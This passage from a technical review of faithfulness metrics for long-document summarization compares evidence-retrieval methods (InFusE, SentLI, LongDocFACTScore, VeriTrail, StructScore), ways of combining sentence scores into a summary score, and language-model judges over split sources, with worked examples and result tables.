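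Length alone hurts performance less than one might expect. Schuster and colleagues paired whole documents, mostly news, with hypotheses of at most 20 tokens. Their model still worked on documents much longer than the premises in its training data, and its performance fell sharply only near its input limit of 512 tokens, where the end of the document gets cut off. On documents above that limit, its F1 (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.21. Checking the hypothesis against each sentence separately and using the strongest result raised this to 0.41.

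The evidence for one summary sentence often comes from several places, which makes it harder to find. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, fuse more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences are too far apart to fit in a window of five sentences. They span 15 sentences or more in 64% of the cases in GovReport and 71% in ChemSumm. AlignScore's 350-token chunks hold only about 12 sentences of average length from GovReport or 14 from ChemSumm, so in both datasets most sets of fused sentences cannot fit in one chunk.

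These percentages are rough because the algorithm that produced them picks source sentences to maximise word overlap with the summary sentence. It can therefore miss a paraphrase or count a source sentence that contributes only an incidental word.

### From the whole source to a few sentences

The simplest approach is to compare each summary sentence with the whole source. The metric cuts the source into chunks that fit the NLI model, scores the sentence against each chunk and averages the scores. If one of a report's five chunks fully supports the sentence and scores 0.95, while the other four score 0.02 each, the average is 0.21. The same sentence would score 0.95 if the report contained only the supporting chunk.

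Zhang and colleagues found that this method gives most faithful sentences scores close to zero. It can still rank summaries sensibly, as its AUC of 79 on GovReport shows, but a fixed threshold would reject nearly everything. Taking the highest chunk score, as AlignScore does, avoids the dilution. But Zhong and Litman object that fixed chunks cut through sections and paragraphs, so they divide the source along its discourse structure instead.

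The simple version of SummaC uses only the best single source sentence, which works when the summary shortens or copies one sentence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, one source sentence scores 0.996 for entailing the summary's claim that Gisele Bündchen wrote about her fashion career on Instagram.

Another summary says that the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described the global economy as "at a delicate juncture" and the outlook for growth as "deteriorating". It is labeled "faithful", but no source sentence scores above 0.10, because the speaker, the quotation and the outlook are in different sentences. (The label looks wrong to me, since the article attributes the speech to the IMF's second in command.) To address this problem of scattered evidence, *FIZZ* extends the premise to as many as three adjacent sentences, which is still far too few for evidence 15 sentences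 apart.

SentLI, the system from Schuster and colleagues, can collect sentences from anywhere in the source. It uses an NLI model to score each source sentence against the summary sentence, then takes the K sentences with the highest entailment scores and the K with the highest contradiction scores. It joins them into one premise and runs the model twice more, once with the supporting sentences first and once with the contradicting ones first, then averages the results.

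Searching with NLI scores has an advantage over searching by similarity, because a sentence like "We discuss later whether X" is very similar to X but is no evidence for it. Schuster and colleagues tested this on contracts of about 80 sentences in which annotators had marked the relevant passages. At 80% recall, NLI scores had a precision of 41%, compared with 31% for the best sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and 6% for word matching. Rerunning the model on the selected sentences, with K = 5, raised the average F1 of its verdicts from 0.42 to 0.53.

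SentLI's weakness is its fixed K. With K = 5, the value Zhang and colleagues used, the premise can have ten sentences even when one would be enough. SentLI picks half of them because they seem to contradict the summary sentence, even if nothing in the source does. This may be why many summary sentences with a wrong name or object scored between 0.4 and 0.6, as many faithful sentences did. SentLI also ranks each source sentence separately, so it can miss one that matters only in combination with another.

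### Searching by similarity

LongDocFACTScore, from Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, searches by similarity because this is much cheaper. It computes an embedding for every sentence, finds the three source sentences closest to each summary sentence and adds the sentence before and after each of them. It scores the summary sentence against each of these three snippets, keeps the highest score and averages over the summary:

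(1/J) · Σⱼ max { metric(sⱼ | sₖ*) : k = 1, 2, 3 }, where sₖ* = sₖ₋₁ + sₖ + sₖ₊₁

Here J is the number of summary sentences, sⱼ is one of them, and sₖ is the source sentence at the centre of the kth snippet. Any metric for short texts can go in the formula. Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore, the log-probability that BART, a text-generating model, would produce the summary sentence from the snippet.

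The metric took 8 seconds to process fifteen medical papers, compared with 134 seconds when it scored every source sentence. On LongSciVerify, the team's own set of labelled summaries, its Kendall's tau with human judgments was 0.61 for both medical and arXiv papers. Plain BARTScore, which cuts off the end of a long paper, reached 0.39 for medical papers and 0.49 for arXiv papers.

However, the labels favour this method, because annotators judged each summary sentence against only two snippets of the paper, which Bishop and colleagues had also selected by embedding similarity. They would mark a sentence as unfaithful if its evidence was elsewhere in the paper, and LongDocFACTScore would tend to make the same mistake. This may also explain why scoring against all the source sentences gave a slightly lower tau (0.575) than scoring against only the three most similar ones (0.610).

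On LongEval, for which annotators considered the full article, LongDocFACTScore's tau was only 0.29, compared with 0.26 for ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. If there is no true relation, the standard error of tau for n summaries is √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))), or 0.11 for the 40 summaries here. The gap of 0.03 is well below that, so it is not evidence that the similarity search helps.

The formula also never joins the three snippets, so it cannot combine distant evidence any better than SummaC. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran six metrics with this kind of search. On legal judgments and science fiction stories, scores tended to be lower for summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source. They take this to mean that metrics handle dispersed evidence poorly.

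Their study has no human labels, so the low scores could in principle be correct, but this seems unlikely for the stories because expert writers wrote the summaries. AlignScore gave these summaries an average score of at most 0.24, even with two neighbouring sentences on each side. For stories like these, *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) proposes a metric that focuses on the relationships between characters.

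### InFusE step by step

InFusE, the metric from Zhang and colleagues, also collects sentences from anywhere in the source but lets their number vary. For each summary sentence it does the following:

1. It runs the NLI model on every source sentence in both directions (source sentence as premise, then summary sentence as premise), adds the two entailment probabilities and ranks the source sentences by this sum.
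2. It puts the top sentence into the premise and records the probability that the premise is neutral towards the summary sentence.
3. It adds the next sentence and runs the model on the longer premise. If the neutral probability falls, it keeps the sentence and repeats this step.
4. If the neutral probability rises or stays the same, it removes the last sentence and stops. The entailment probability for the remaining premise is the score of the summary sentence.

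The score of the whole summary is the average over its sentences.

The reverse direction in step 1 helps with fusion. For example, one summary sentence combines the rugby club Wigan Warriors' decision not to appeal against a player's eight-game ban with the reason for the ban. The source sentence "We will be making no appeal" cannot entail both facts, and scores 0.004. The reverse score is 0.930 because the summary sentence entails the source sentence, so InFusE ranks that source sentence highly. InFusE uses reverse scores only for ranking.

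The printed algorithm mistakenly sets the initial neutral probability to 0. No probability is below 0, so the loop would stop at the first sentence and return an empty premise. The real starting value must be higher, because InFusE keeps an average of 1.8 to 4.9 sentences, depending on the dataset. A value of 1 would work. The paper's text and algorithm also differ on whether the sentence that triggers the stop stays in the premise. The steps above follow the algorithm and leave it out.

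The paper's main example is a summary sentence stating that the airline Lufthansa has launched a fresh legal challenge against a pilots' strike that could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the claim about the legal challenge but never mentions 1,000 flights, so annotators marked the sentence as unfaithful. The table uses the paper's ranking by forward entailment, with invented neutral probabilities and a starting value of 1.

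| Source sentence added | Neutral probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The strike will affect around 100,000 passengers | 0.40 | below 1, keep |
| Lufthansa lost an appeal but is making a further legal challenge | 0.25 | below 0.40, keep |
| A separate dispute led Eurowings to cancel more than 60 flights | 0.31 | above 0.25, remove and stop |

The final premise contains the first two sentences. Its neutral probability is 0.25, so the entailment and contradiction probabilities add up to 0.75. InFusE misses the invented number if the model assigns 0.70 to entailment, but catches it if the 0.70 goes to contradiction. The stopping rule favors a premise with a low neutral probability, which does not guarantee that the model chooses correctly between entailment and contradiction.

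The rule can also stop too early. If a fourth sentence would have lowered the neutral probability to 0.05, InFusE would never reach that sentence, because it stops when the third raises the probability to 0.31. Zhang and colleagues call this a local minimum and suggest stopping only after a large rise. If the required rise were 0.10, for example, the third sentence's increase of 0.06 would not end the search.

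A rule that keeps adding sentences to the premise for longer can miss errors, because longer premises make the NLI model more likely to accept them. When Zhang and colleagues extended the premise from one to ten sentences for unfaithful sentences from arXiv and GovReport, the average entailment score rose, even though each added sentence ranked lower than the one before.

Varying the number of sentences seems to contribute less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Averaged over the seven tasks, InFusE has an AUC of 65.8, a version with a fixed number of sentences has 65.0, and SentLI has 62.6. Most of the advantage over SentLI therefore remains without the stopping rule, and probably comes from the two-way ranking and from leaving out the sentences that SentLI selects for contradiction.

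### Splitting the summary sentence

A second version of InFusE rewrites each summary sentence as several shorter ones before looking for evidence. It does this with a T5-large language model trained on Wikipedia claims that GPT-3 had split. Each shorter sentence gets its own premise and score, and the original sentence gets the lowest of these scores.

This makes the search easier in the Lufthansa example. The source sentence about the further legal challenge ranks only second for the full summary sentence, but first by a wide margin for the part about the challenge. The part about 1,000 flights gets a separate score, so strong support for the challenge can no longer compensate for the invented number.

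Splitting summary sentences into parts raised InFusE's AUC from 71.4 to 73.9 on arXiv and from 54.1 to 59.3 on ChemSumm, where summary sentences are dense and often combine several source sentences. It lowered the AUC from 53.2 to 49.4 on MultiNews and from 76.2 to 73.3 on CNN/DailyMail. Zhang and colleagues explain that these summaries copy more of their sources, so most parts match a single source sentence after splitting and a variable premise helps little. Mistakes in the split then only add noise, and because the lowest score is used, one bad part can determine the result.

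The explanation is reasonable, but the numbers support it only weakly. The changes on arXiv and MultiNews are smaller than the standard error of a single AUC, and the average over all seven tasks rises only from 65.8 to 66.1.

The same split sentences affect other metrics differently. SentLI gains 12 points on arXiv and reaches 76.4, higher than either version of InFusE. The trained version of SummaC loses 17 points on arXiv and gains 16 on GovReport. These differences are a reason to test splitting with an existing metric on the kind of text it will be used for. Zhang and colleagues' published code makes this easy for InFusE because splitting and reverse ranking have separate switches.

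### Errors that better search cannot fix

InFusE sometimes finds the right evidence but still misses an error in the summary. In one example from GovReport, the source describes memorials that are either on federal land without federal funding or on nonfederal land with federal assistance. The summary swaps the two kinds of land, and InFusE gives it a score close to 1. In another, according to the source, one agency carried out about 90% of a group of projects, but the summary credits two agencies. Both times, InFusE selected the relevant source sentence, but the NLI model accepted the summary's inaccurate near-copy of it.

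All the metrics in the comparison, including InFusE, also gave fairly high scores to sentences in which a pronoun or other reference pointed to the wrong thing, though there were few such cases. They did poorly on ungrammatical sentences too. InFusE did better on information from outside the source, because nothing in the source makes the neutral probability fall for long and so the premise stays short.

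InFusE is also slow. For each summary sentence, if the source has M sentences, SummaC calls the NLI model M times, SentLI calls it M + 1 times, and InFusE calls it about 2M + k + 1 times, where k is the number of sentences it keeps. An average arXiv paper in DiverSumm has 195 sentences and its summary has about six, so InFusE makes roughly 2,400 calls and SentLI 1,200. LongDocFACTScore computes about 200 embeddings and runs its metric 19 times. Zhang and colleagues suggest skipping the reverse direction when the forward score is already high, which would avoid up to half of InFusE's calls.

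### Newer checkers for very long sources

In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to write 4 to 10 questions per summary and answer them from the source, without sentence retrieval. Their metric otherwise works like QAFactEval. They tested it on seven datasets with sources of 400 to 27,000 words and report a Kendall's tau of up to 0.68 for consistency on long documents.

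That is the best case, and the comparison covers only other question-answering metrics, so it doesn't show whether the method beats InFusE or a trained checker. The ten-question limit is a problem for long summaries. A GovReport summary averages 15 sentences, so at one question per sentence, at least five would go unchecked.

The description of the score is also unclear. The pseudocode divides by the total number of questions, but the text describes an average of the answer similarities that exceed a threshold. If that average excludes answers below the threshold, a summary with one correct answer out of ten could get a high score.

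*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) provides the most useful recent test of evidence search. It checks one claim at a time. A language model reads numbered source sentences and returns the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't match a source sentence, so the model cannot invent evidence. In a second prompt, a language model gives a verdict based on the full passages around the selected sentences, because a sentence like "He served as its CEO" doesn't identify the person or the company.

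VeriTrail is meant for texts that a model wrote in stages, such as a book summary made from chapter summaries. It starts with the last intermediate texts and works back to the source. A setting called q determines how many "not fully supported" verdicts in a row end the search.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens each, and on 560 claims from answers to questions about 1,479 news articles. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. VeriTrail and the embedding search both used GPT-4o with the same prompt to judge the claims.

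| Method | Evidence | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | sentences that a language model selects | 84.6 | 83.0 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | the same, with a longer search | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Embedding search | the 15 most similar passages | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | the best one or two chunks of about 32,000 tokens | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| AlignScore | the best chunk of about 350 tokens | 67.5 | 62.7 |
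| InFusE | a variable number of sentences | 59.5 | 50.1 |

On the news articles, InFusE rejects every unsupported claim but also 99.7% of the supported ones. The threshold may be part of the problem, since Metropolitansky and Larson tried only values from 0.5 to 0.9, and the lowest worked best. The two-way ranking may also fail with tens of thousands of sentences, because many are short and vague enough to get a high reverse score by accident and could push the real evidence down the list.

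Unlike the other methods in the table, VeriTrail can use the intermediate texts, which gives it an advantage. To test how much this matters, Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but selected sentences with embedding search instead of a language model. On a subset of 415 claims, this version did worse than full VeriTrail on both datasets. On the books, it also did worse than embedding search without tracing. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a language model reading the source for evidence, which fits Schuster and colleagues' earlier result that inference finds better evidence than similarity. VeriTrail can also check a summary written in a single step, but neither dataset tests this.

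The choice of q depends on whether missing unsupported claims or wrongly flagging supported ones matters more. On the books, VeriTrail with q = 1 catches 87% of unsupported claims, but only 44% of the claims it flags are unsupported. With q = 3, it catches 71%, and 76% of its flags are correct, because the longer search has more chances to find evidence it missed at first.

Using VeriTrail with GPT-4o and q = 1 to check a claim from a book summary cost $0.90 at 2025 prices, compared with $0.12 for embedding search and $1.65 for a human annotator. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriTrail cost $0.09 per claim and still beat the other methods. At these rates, checking a summary with 30 claims costs $2.70 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $27 with GPT-4o.

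## Turning sentence scores into a score for the summary

Checking a summary piece by piece gives a score for each sentence or claim. Anyone who wants to accept, reject or rank whole summaries has to combine these scores. Most metrics take the mean, as Mujahid and colleagues did in their stress test. The mean treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and every sentence as equally important, so strong support for one sentence can make up for missing support for another.

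*FIZZ* splits the summary into short factual statements and takes the minimum of their scores. The minimum follows the strict definition of faithfulness, but it makes the summary's score depend entirely on the checker being right about the lowest-scoring statement. Schuster and colleagues call the mean "soft" and the minimum "hard" aggregation.

### False alarms add up

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of faithful sentences, its mistakes are independent, and a summary fails if any sentence is flagged. The probabilities multiply, as they do for a summariser's own errors, so 95% of faithful one-sentence summaries pass, but only 46% (0.95¹⁵) of faithful fifteen-sentence summaries do. To pass 95% of faithful fifteen-sentence summaries, the checker could wrongly flag at most 0.34% of faithful sentences.

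The same checker therefore looks much worse on long summaries. If it also catches 80% of unfaithful sentences, its balanced accuracy on one-sentence summaries is (95% + 80%) / 2 = 87.5%. On fifteen-sentence summaries with either one error or none, it passes 46% of the faithful ones and flags 90% of the unfaithful ones, sometimes because it mistakes a faithful sentence for an error. Its balanced accuracy is then 68%.

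This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the checker's errors are independent. A checker that misreads the terminology of one report will produce many false alarms on summaries of that report and fewer elsewhere, so more faithful summaries pass than the formula predicts. False alarms are still common in practice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flagged instances found 284 real hallucinations and 235 checker errors. Most of the rest came from differences between sources.

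One remedy is to check flagged sentences again. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which tests AI-written scientific papers, uses GPT-5.4 to label claims. A coding agent then checks every claim labelled as contradictory and can overturn the label. If a second check cleared four out of five false alarms, the false-alarm rate per sentence would fall from 5% to 1%, and 86% of faithful fifteen-sentence summaries would pass. The second check can also clear real errors, so it needs testing on those too.

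### What a mean hides

When sentence scores are averaged, one false alarm among fifteen sentences barely lowers the summary's score, but neither does one real error. Suppose fourteen sentences in a summary of a government report score 0.95 and the last, which reverses the report's main recommendation, scores 0.05. The mean is 0.89. A completely faithful summary whose sentences all score 0.88, perhaps because it rewords the report more freely, would rank below it.

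Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on long answers to 6,733 questions in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o falsify the most important fact in each answer and change as little else as possible. One altered answer made Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. For questions with a single correct answer, the average share of supported claims fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. These answers contained about 22 claims each, so one false claim should lower the share by about 4.5 points, not far from the actual drop of 6 points.

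A stricter measure, the share of answers with at least one unsupported vital claim, rose from 45% to 90%. It is very sensitive to the falsified fact, but it also flags almost half of the unaltered answers. Some of those flags were probably correct, since GPT-4o wrote the answers and makes mistakes.

The same data suggest that unsupported claims cluster in certain answers. Answers to open-ended questions had 11.3 vital claims on average, and 82.7% of these were supported. If each claim were supported or unsupported independently of the others, about 88% of answers would contain an unsupported vital claim, but only 53% did. Part of the gap arises because answers differ in how many vital claims they make, but some answers probably also have a much larger share of unsupported claims than others.

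### Which rule agrees better with people

On short news, taking the mean of the sentence scores performs similarly to taking the minimum. Laban and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 72.1% with the mean and 68.8% with the minimum. Schuster and colleagues used a different NLI model on the same benchmark and found that the minimum scored 0.2 points higher than the mean.

The differences are larger on long summaries. The table shows balanced accuracies from Wan and colleagues for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and for GPT-4o given the whole source. It leaves out PubMed and SQuALITY, where both rules give identical scores.

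| Dataset | What annotators judged | MiniCheck, minimum | MiniCheck, mean | GPT-4o, minimum | GPT-4o, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | each sentence | 76.0 | 57.0 | 73.1 | 57.6 |
| GovReport | each sentence | 64.7 | 55.1 | 64.7 | 61.6 |
| DiverseSumm | each sentence | 53.5 | 54.1 | 60.6 | 57.4 |
| QMSum | whole summary | 56.6 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| MultiNews | whole summary | 47.8 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 52.2 |
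| ChemSumm | whole summary | 46.8 | 57.9 | 51.4 | 63.4 |

(Wan and colleagues' main results give MiniCheck 50.0% on GovReport. According to their fuller results, that figure belongs to the maximum over sentences, and the mean gives 55.1%.)

The minimum works better in five of the six comparisons where annotators judged each sentence, and the mean works better in five of the six where they judged the whole summary. A third checker, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, fits this pattern less well because it does much better with the minimum on ChemSumm. Many of the gaps are also within noise for 90 summaries. Still, the pattern makes sense if people who judge a whole summary overlook a single bad sentence.

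Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, argue that people judge a summary by averaging over its sentences. They had five open-weight language models judge every summary sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the mean and the minimum of each summary's sentence scores with the human label for the whole summary. On two benchmarks of short summaries, the mean correlated better with the human labels for all five models. On DiverSumm, the mean correlated better for three of the five, and for the largest model the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.41 and 0.40. The mixed result on DiverSumm is unsurprising, because just over half of its labels are based on judgments of every sentence.

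The minimum could also correlate less well simply because it is more sensitive to the models' mistakes. Zhang, Feng and Zhou address this by checking that the models' error rates stay below a calculated limit. But the comparison also depends on how many errors the bad summaries contain. Suppose summaries have eight sentences, half of the summaries are faithful, and people label them strictly and without mistakes. The table shows how well a checker's combined verdicts would then correlate with the labels.

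| Checker's error rate per sentence | Wrong sentences in each bad summary | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 12% | 1 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

In the first row, the mean has a much higher correlation than the minimum even though the people have no bias. A higher correlation for the mean is therefore weak evidence of how people label. The table also suggests that the minimum becomes a better choice as checkers improve and summarisers make fewer errors.

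The manual review in *Averaging Bias* is better evidence. In DiverSumm, 7% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models flagged. An annotator checked ten such sentences and confirmed that five were unfaithful. In HaluEval, a benchmark of short news summaries, the annotator confirmed 24 of 27 such sentences as unfaithful. Some "faithful" labels are wrong, and a metric can match them more often by missing the same errors.

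The same problem can arise when annotators score every point separately. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) computes the mean, minimum and maximum score over the points of a dialogue summary, but compares all three with the mean human judgment, which favours the mean.

### Whole summaries and single sentences

A checker that reads the whole summary at once has no sentence scores to combine, but this works badly if it was trained on single sentences. Zhong and Litman found that MiniCheck-FT5 (770 million parameters) had an average AUC of 55.8 on DiverSumm when given whole summaries, and 68.0 when they scored each sentence separately and took the mean. The AUC rose on all five parts of DiverSumm, most on arXiv (from 61.8 to 78.7) and QMSum (from 45.3 to 60.7).

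Splitting may not explain the entire gain. The AUC also rose on the XSum part of AggreFact, from 75.0 to 79.6, even though almost all of those summaries have only one sentence, so something else must have differed between the two set-ups. On the Canadian court opinions, scoring by sentence made almost no difference (61.3 and 61.1). Still, sentence-by-sentence scoring is the sensible default for this kind of checker because a gain of 12 points is large.

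### StructScore

A plain mean weights every sentence equally. Zhong and Litman's metric, StructScore, instead lowers the scores of the types of sentences that often contain errors. It also changes how a checker divides the source.

Both steps use rhetorical structure theory, which represents a text as a tree. The leaves are short phrases called elementary discourse units, and the branches join them into sentences, paragraphs and the whole text. Where two parts join, the more important one is the nucleus and the supplementary one is the satellite. For example, one sentence reports Mr. Watkins saying that volume is down and will probably fall further, making expansion unnecessary. It has four units, and "Mr. Watkins said" is a satellite because it only attributes the other three.

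A unit's depth score is higher if the unit remains important closer to the root of the tree. The three units about volume and expansion score 4, the maximum for this tree, and the attribution scores 3. A sentence takes the highest score among its units, so a sentence with a low score is peripheral to the text. Dividing by the depth of the tree makes scores from different texts comparable.

Zhong and Litman looked for errors in 3,138 labelled sentences from the arXiv and GovReport summaries. Sentences with errors had lower depth scores (t ≈ −9) and were somewhat more likely to contain more than one unit (about 84%, compared with 77% of faithful sentences). The 84% is an average of the percentages for each error type, weighted by frequency.

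StructScore turns these findings into two adjustments. Let sᵢ be the checker's score for sentence i, xᵢ the sentence's normalised depth score and x̄ the mean depth score in the summary. The first formula lowers the scores of peripheral sentences and raises those of central ones:

f(sᵢ) = sᵢ^(1 + x̄ − xᵢ)

The second penalises complex sentences, where hᵢ is the height of the sentence's own part of the tree and α is a tuning factor:

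sᵢ* = f(sᵢ)^(1 + α·hᵢ)

For example, suppose a sentence has a score of 0.8 and a depth score of 0.3, in a summary with a mean depth score of 0.5. The first exponent is 1.2, which reduces the score to about 0.77. If the height is 2 and α is 1, the second exponent is 3, which reduces it further to 0.45. The same two steps would reduce a score of 0.99 only to 0.96, so they mainly affect sentences whose scores are uncertain. The summary's score is the mean of the adjusted scores.

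The adjustment adds no evidence about whether the source supports the sentence. If two summaries have equally good support, the one with more complicated sentences gets the lower score. A threshold that worked for the original scores will also be too high for the adjusted ones.

StructScore divides the source between the highest branches of its tree. In one 688-unit document, the first level separates units 1–648 from units 649–688, and the second level splits the longer part after unit 325. StructScore then cuts any part still too long for the checker into ordinary chunks. In a GovReport example, AlignScore's usual chunks separate two neighbouring sentences about how the investigators chose their sample, while the tree keeps them together.

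The table shows AUCs for MiniCheck-FT5, scored by sentence, with each change and with both.

| Dataset | By sentence | Adjusted scores | Level-1 segmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 83.2 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| arXiv | 78.7 | 79.4 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| ChemSumm | 59.7 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.1 |
| QMSum | 60.7 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 60.7 |
| MultiNews | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.8 | 38.5 |
| DiverSumm average | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.3 |
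| Court opinions | 61.1 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 72.6 |

Segmentation helps much more than adjusting the scores, but it lowers the result on MultiNews from 57.7 to 44.8, which cancels most of the gain in the average. The parser failed on the joined articles in MultiNews, so Zhong and Litman had to parse each article separately. Since every metric scores near chance on MultiNews, the drop may mean little. Without that dataset, segmentation raises the average from 70.6 to 74.4.

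Part of this gain may come from smaller chunks rather than the discourse tree, because MiniCheck normally uses chunks of 500 tokens, while the segmentation procedure follows AlignScore's limit of 350. AlignScore, whose limit stays the same, gains only 2 points on arXiv from level-1 segmentation, compared with 6.6 for MiniCheck. On the court opinions, the same segmentation raises MiniCheck by 8 points and lowers AlignScore by 14, but neither change is reliable with only 50 opinions.

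Adjusting the scores improves some other metrics more. It raises AlignScore from 77.5 to 81.2 on arXiv and InFusE from 68.1 to 74.3. For AlignScore, the penalty for complex sentences produces the entire gain without the depth score. Counting the words in a sentence might therefore work as well, and testing this would show whether the adjustment needs a parser.

The arXiv and GovReport results are also not fully independent of the method's design. Zhong and Litman set α to 1 using the fifth of DiverSumm that they held out for tuning, but they had already studied the errors in all the arXiv and GovReport summaries before they designed the formulas. The scientific papers in LongSciVerify are a better test. Adjusting MiniCheck's scores on that dataset lowered Kendall's tau from 0.56 to 0.53 for medical papers and raised it from 0.53 to 0.55 for arXiv papers. StructScore is quick to try, since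 parsing DiverSumm takes only a few minutes, but anyone using it on a new kind of text should compare it with the plain mean first.

### Verdicts, shares and counts

A yes-or-no verdict suits a decision about a single summary, such as whether to publish it without review. It works best if the checker raises few false alarms and the user can see which sentence caused the rejection. The share of unsupported sentences is usually more informative for comparing summarisers, because it does not automatically get worse as summaries get longer.

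*PrefixNLI* (2025) reports the opposite share, the proportion of sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepts, averaged over summaries. *Faithful by Design* (2026), which evaluates 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, reports both the mean entailment score and the share of sentences that score above 0.5. The two measures can differ considerably. If all ten sentences in a summary score 0.6, the mean is 0.6 and the share is 100%. If six score 1 and four score 0, the mean is still 0.6 but the share is 60%.

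A share also makes it possible to correct for the checker's mistakes. If the checker flags a share q of all sentences, wrongly flags a share f of the faithful ones and catches a share r of the unfaithful ones, the true share of unfaithful sentences is

u = (q − f) / (r − f)

With f = 5% and r = 80%, a summariser with 11% of its sentences flagged has a true error rate of about 8%. Estimating f and r requires human labels for sentences of the same kind, and the correction works only for averages over many summaries. It can't show which flags in a particular summary are wrong.

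Padding a summary lowers its share of unsupported sentences without fixing any errors. A fifteen-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a share of 6.7%, and adding five obvious but correct sentences lowers it to 5%. Reporting the number of unsupported sentences alongside the share exposes this.

Neither number measures how serious the errors are. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* counts major contradictions, such as wrong figures or invented results, separately from minor ones, such as imprecise wording. In the cardiology audit, about two thirds of the confirmed hallucinations changed a numerical threshold or the strength or logic of a recommendation. Such a change may affect only one sentence in a long summary, so a user who relies on the share should still read the lowest-scoring sentences.

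## Language models as judges of long inputs

NLI models and small checkers can't read a long source whole, so users have to split it into pieces. Large language models usually can, so anyone using one as a judge has to choose whether to split the source. A judge that sees the whole source can combine distant passages, but it may overlook a relevant one. Splitting the source gives the judge less to read each time, but it then returns several verdicts on the same summary sentence.

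### Merging verdicts across pieces

Checking each sentence of an eight-sentence summary against each of ten articles produces 80 verdicts. These must be combined first across articles, to score each sentence, and then across sentences, to score the whole summary.

Suppose a summary says that a minister resigned on Tuesday. One of four articles reports this and the other three don't mention it, so checking the claim against each article gives verdicts of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The maximum is 1, the mean 0.25 and the minimum 0. The maximum is right, because one article is enough to support the claim and its absence from the others isn't evidence against it. The mean would favour facts that many articles repeat, and the minimum would accept only facts that all four contain. Taking the maximum across summary sentences, though, would give the whole summary a score of 1 even if only one sentence were supported.

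The maximum fails when a summary sentence needs more than one piece to support it. If one article reports job cuts at a carmaker and another reports job cuts at its rival, neither article alone supports the sentence "Both carmakers cut jobs", so the maximum is 0.

Splitting a source into pieces and taking the highest score across them also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts an unsupported sentence 2% of the time for each piece, independently of the others, the sentence will be accepted 18% of the time with ten pieces (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 87% with a hundred. Using many small pieces therefore requires a judge that almost never accepts an unsupported sentence.

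### Whole sources and pieces on LongFormFact

In October 2024, Wan and colleagues compared these options on LongFormFact, their pooled benchmark of eight datasets. They gave GPT-4o a document and one summary sentence and asked for a "Yes" or "No" with a reason of up to 50 words. The document was either the whole source or one natural part of it, such as a news article or a section of a paper. They also ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the natural parts and on its default fixed-size chunks.

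The table shows average balanced accuracy, with and without the two smallest datasets. All rows except the last take the mean over summary sentences.

| Judge | Source | Merging across pieces | All eight datasets | Without PubMed and SQuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | whole | none | 64.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | natural parts | maximum | 63.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | natural parts | mean | 59.9 | 55.7 |
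| GPT-4o | natural parts | minimum | 57.8 | 54.6 |
| MiniCheck | natural parts | maximum | 63.3 | 56.5 |
| MiniCheck | fixed chunks | maximum | 62.3 | 56.0 |
| MiniCheck, maximum over summary sentences | fixed chunks | maximum | 59.6 | 52.3 |

PubMed and SQuALITY make up 8% of the benchmark but account for a quarter of the eight-dataset average. The better set-ups score between 76% and 85% on them. Without these two datasets, GPT-4o's lead over MiniCheck grows from less than one point to three, and both models score below 60%.

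MiniCheck's accuracy is one point higher with natural parts than with fixed chunks when both figures take the mean over summary sentences. Wan and colleagues conclude that natural parts suit MiniCheck better based on a larger gain, from 59.6% to 63.3%. Most of that gain comes from switching between the maximum over summary sentences, used for the lower figure, and the mean, used for the higher one.

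The sources in QMSum, GovReport and SQuALITY have no natural parts, so the "whole" and "split" versions should give GPT-4o the same text. Its accuracy still differs between them by 3.6 points on QMSum, 1.6 on GovReport and 3.9 on SQuALITY, which indicates how noisy the results are. The 0.8-point gap between the whole source and the maximum is therefore no reason to prefer either. The evidence against the minimum is stronger, since on the five datasets that do have parts it averages 52.2%, compared with 61.0% for the maximum and 62.1% for the whole source.

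Judging articles separately should lose the most on DiverseSumm, which has ten articles per summary. GPT-4o scores 57.4% there when it judges the summary against all ten articles together, and 53.0% when it judges against each article separately and the highest score is used. This difference is in the expected direction, but it isn't much larger than the differences between scores on identical inputs.

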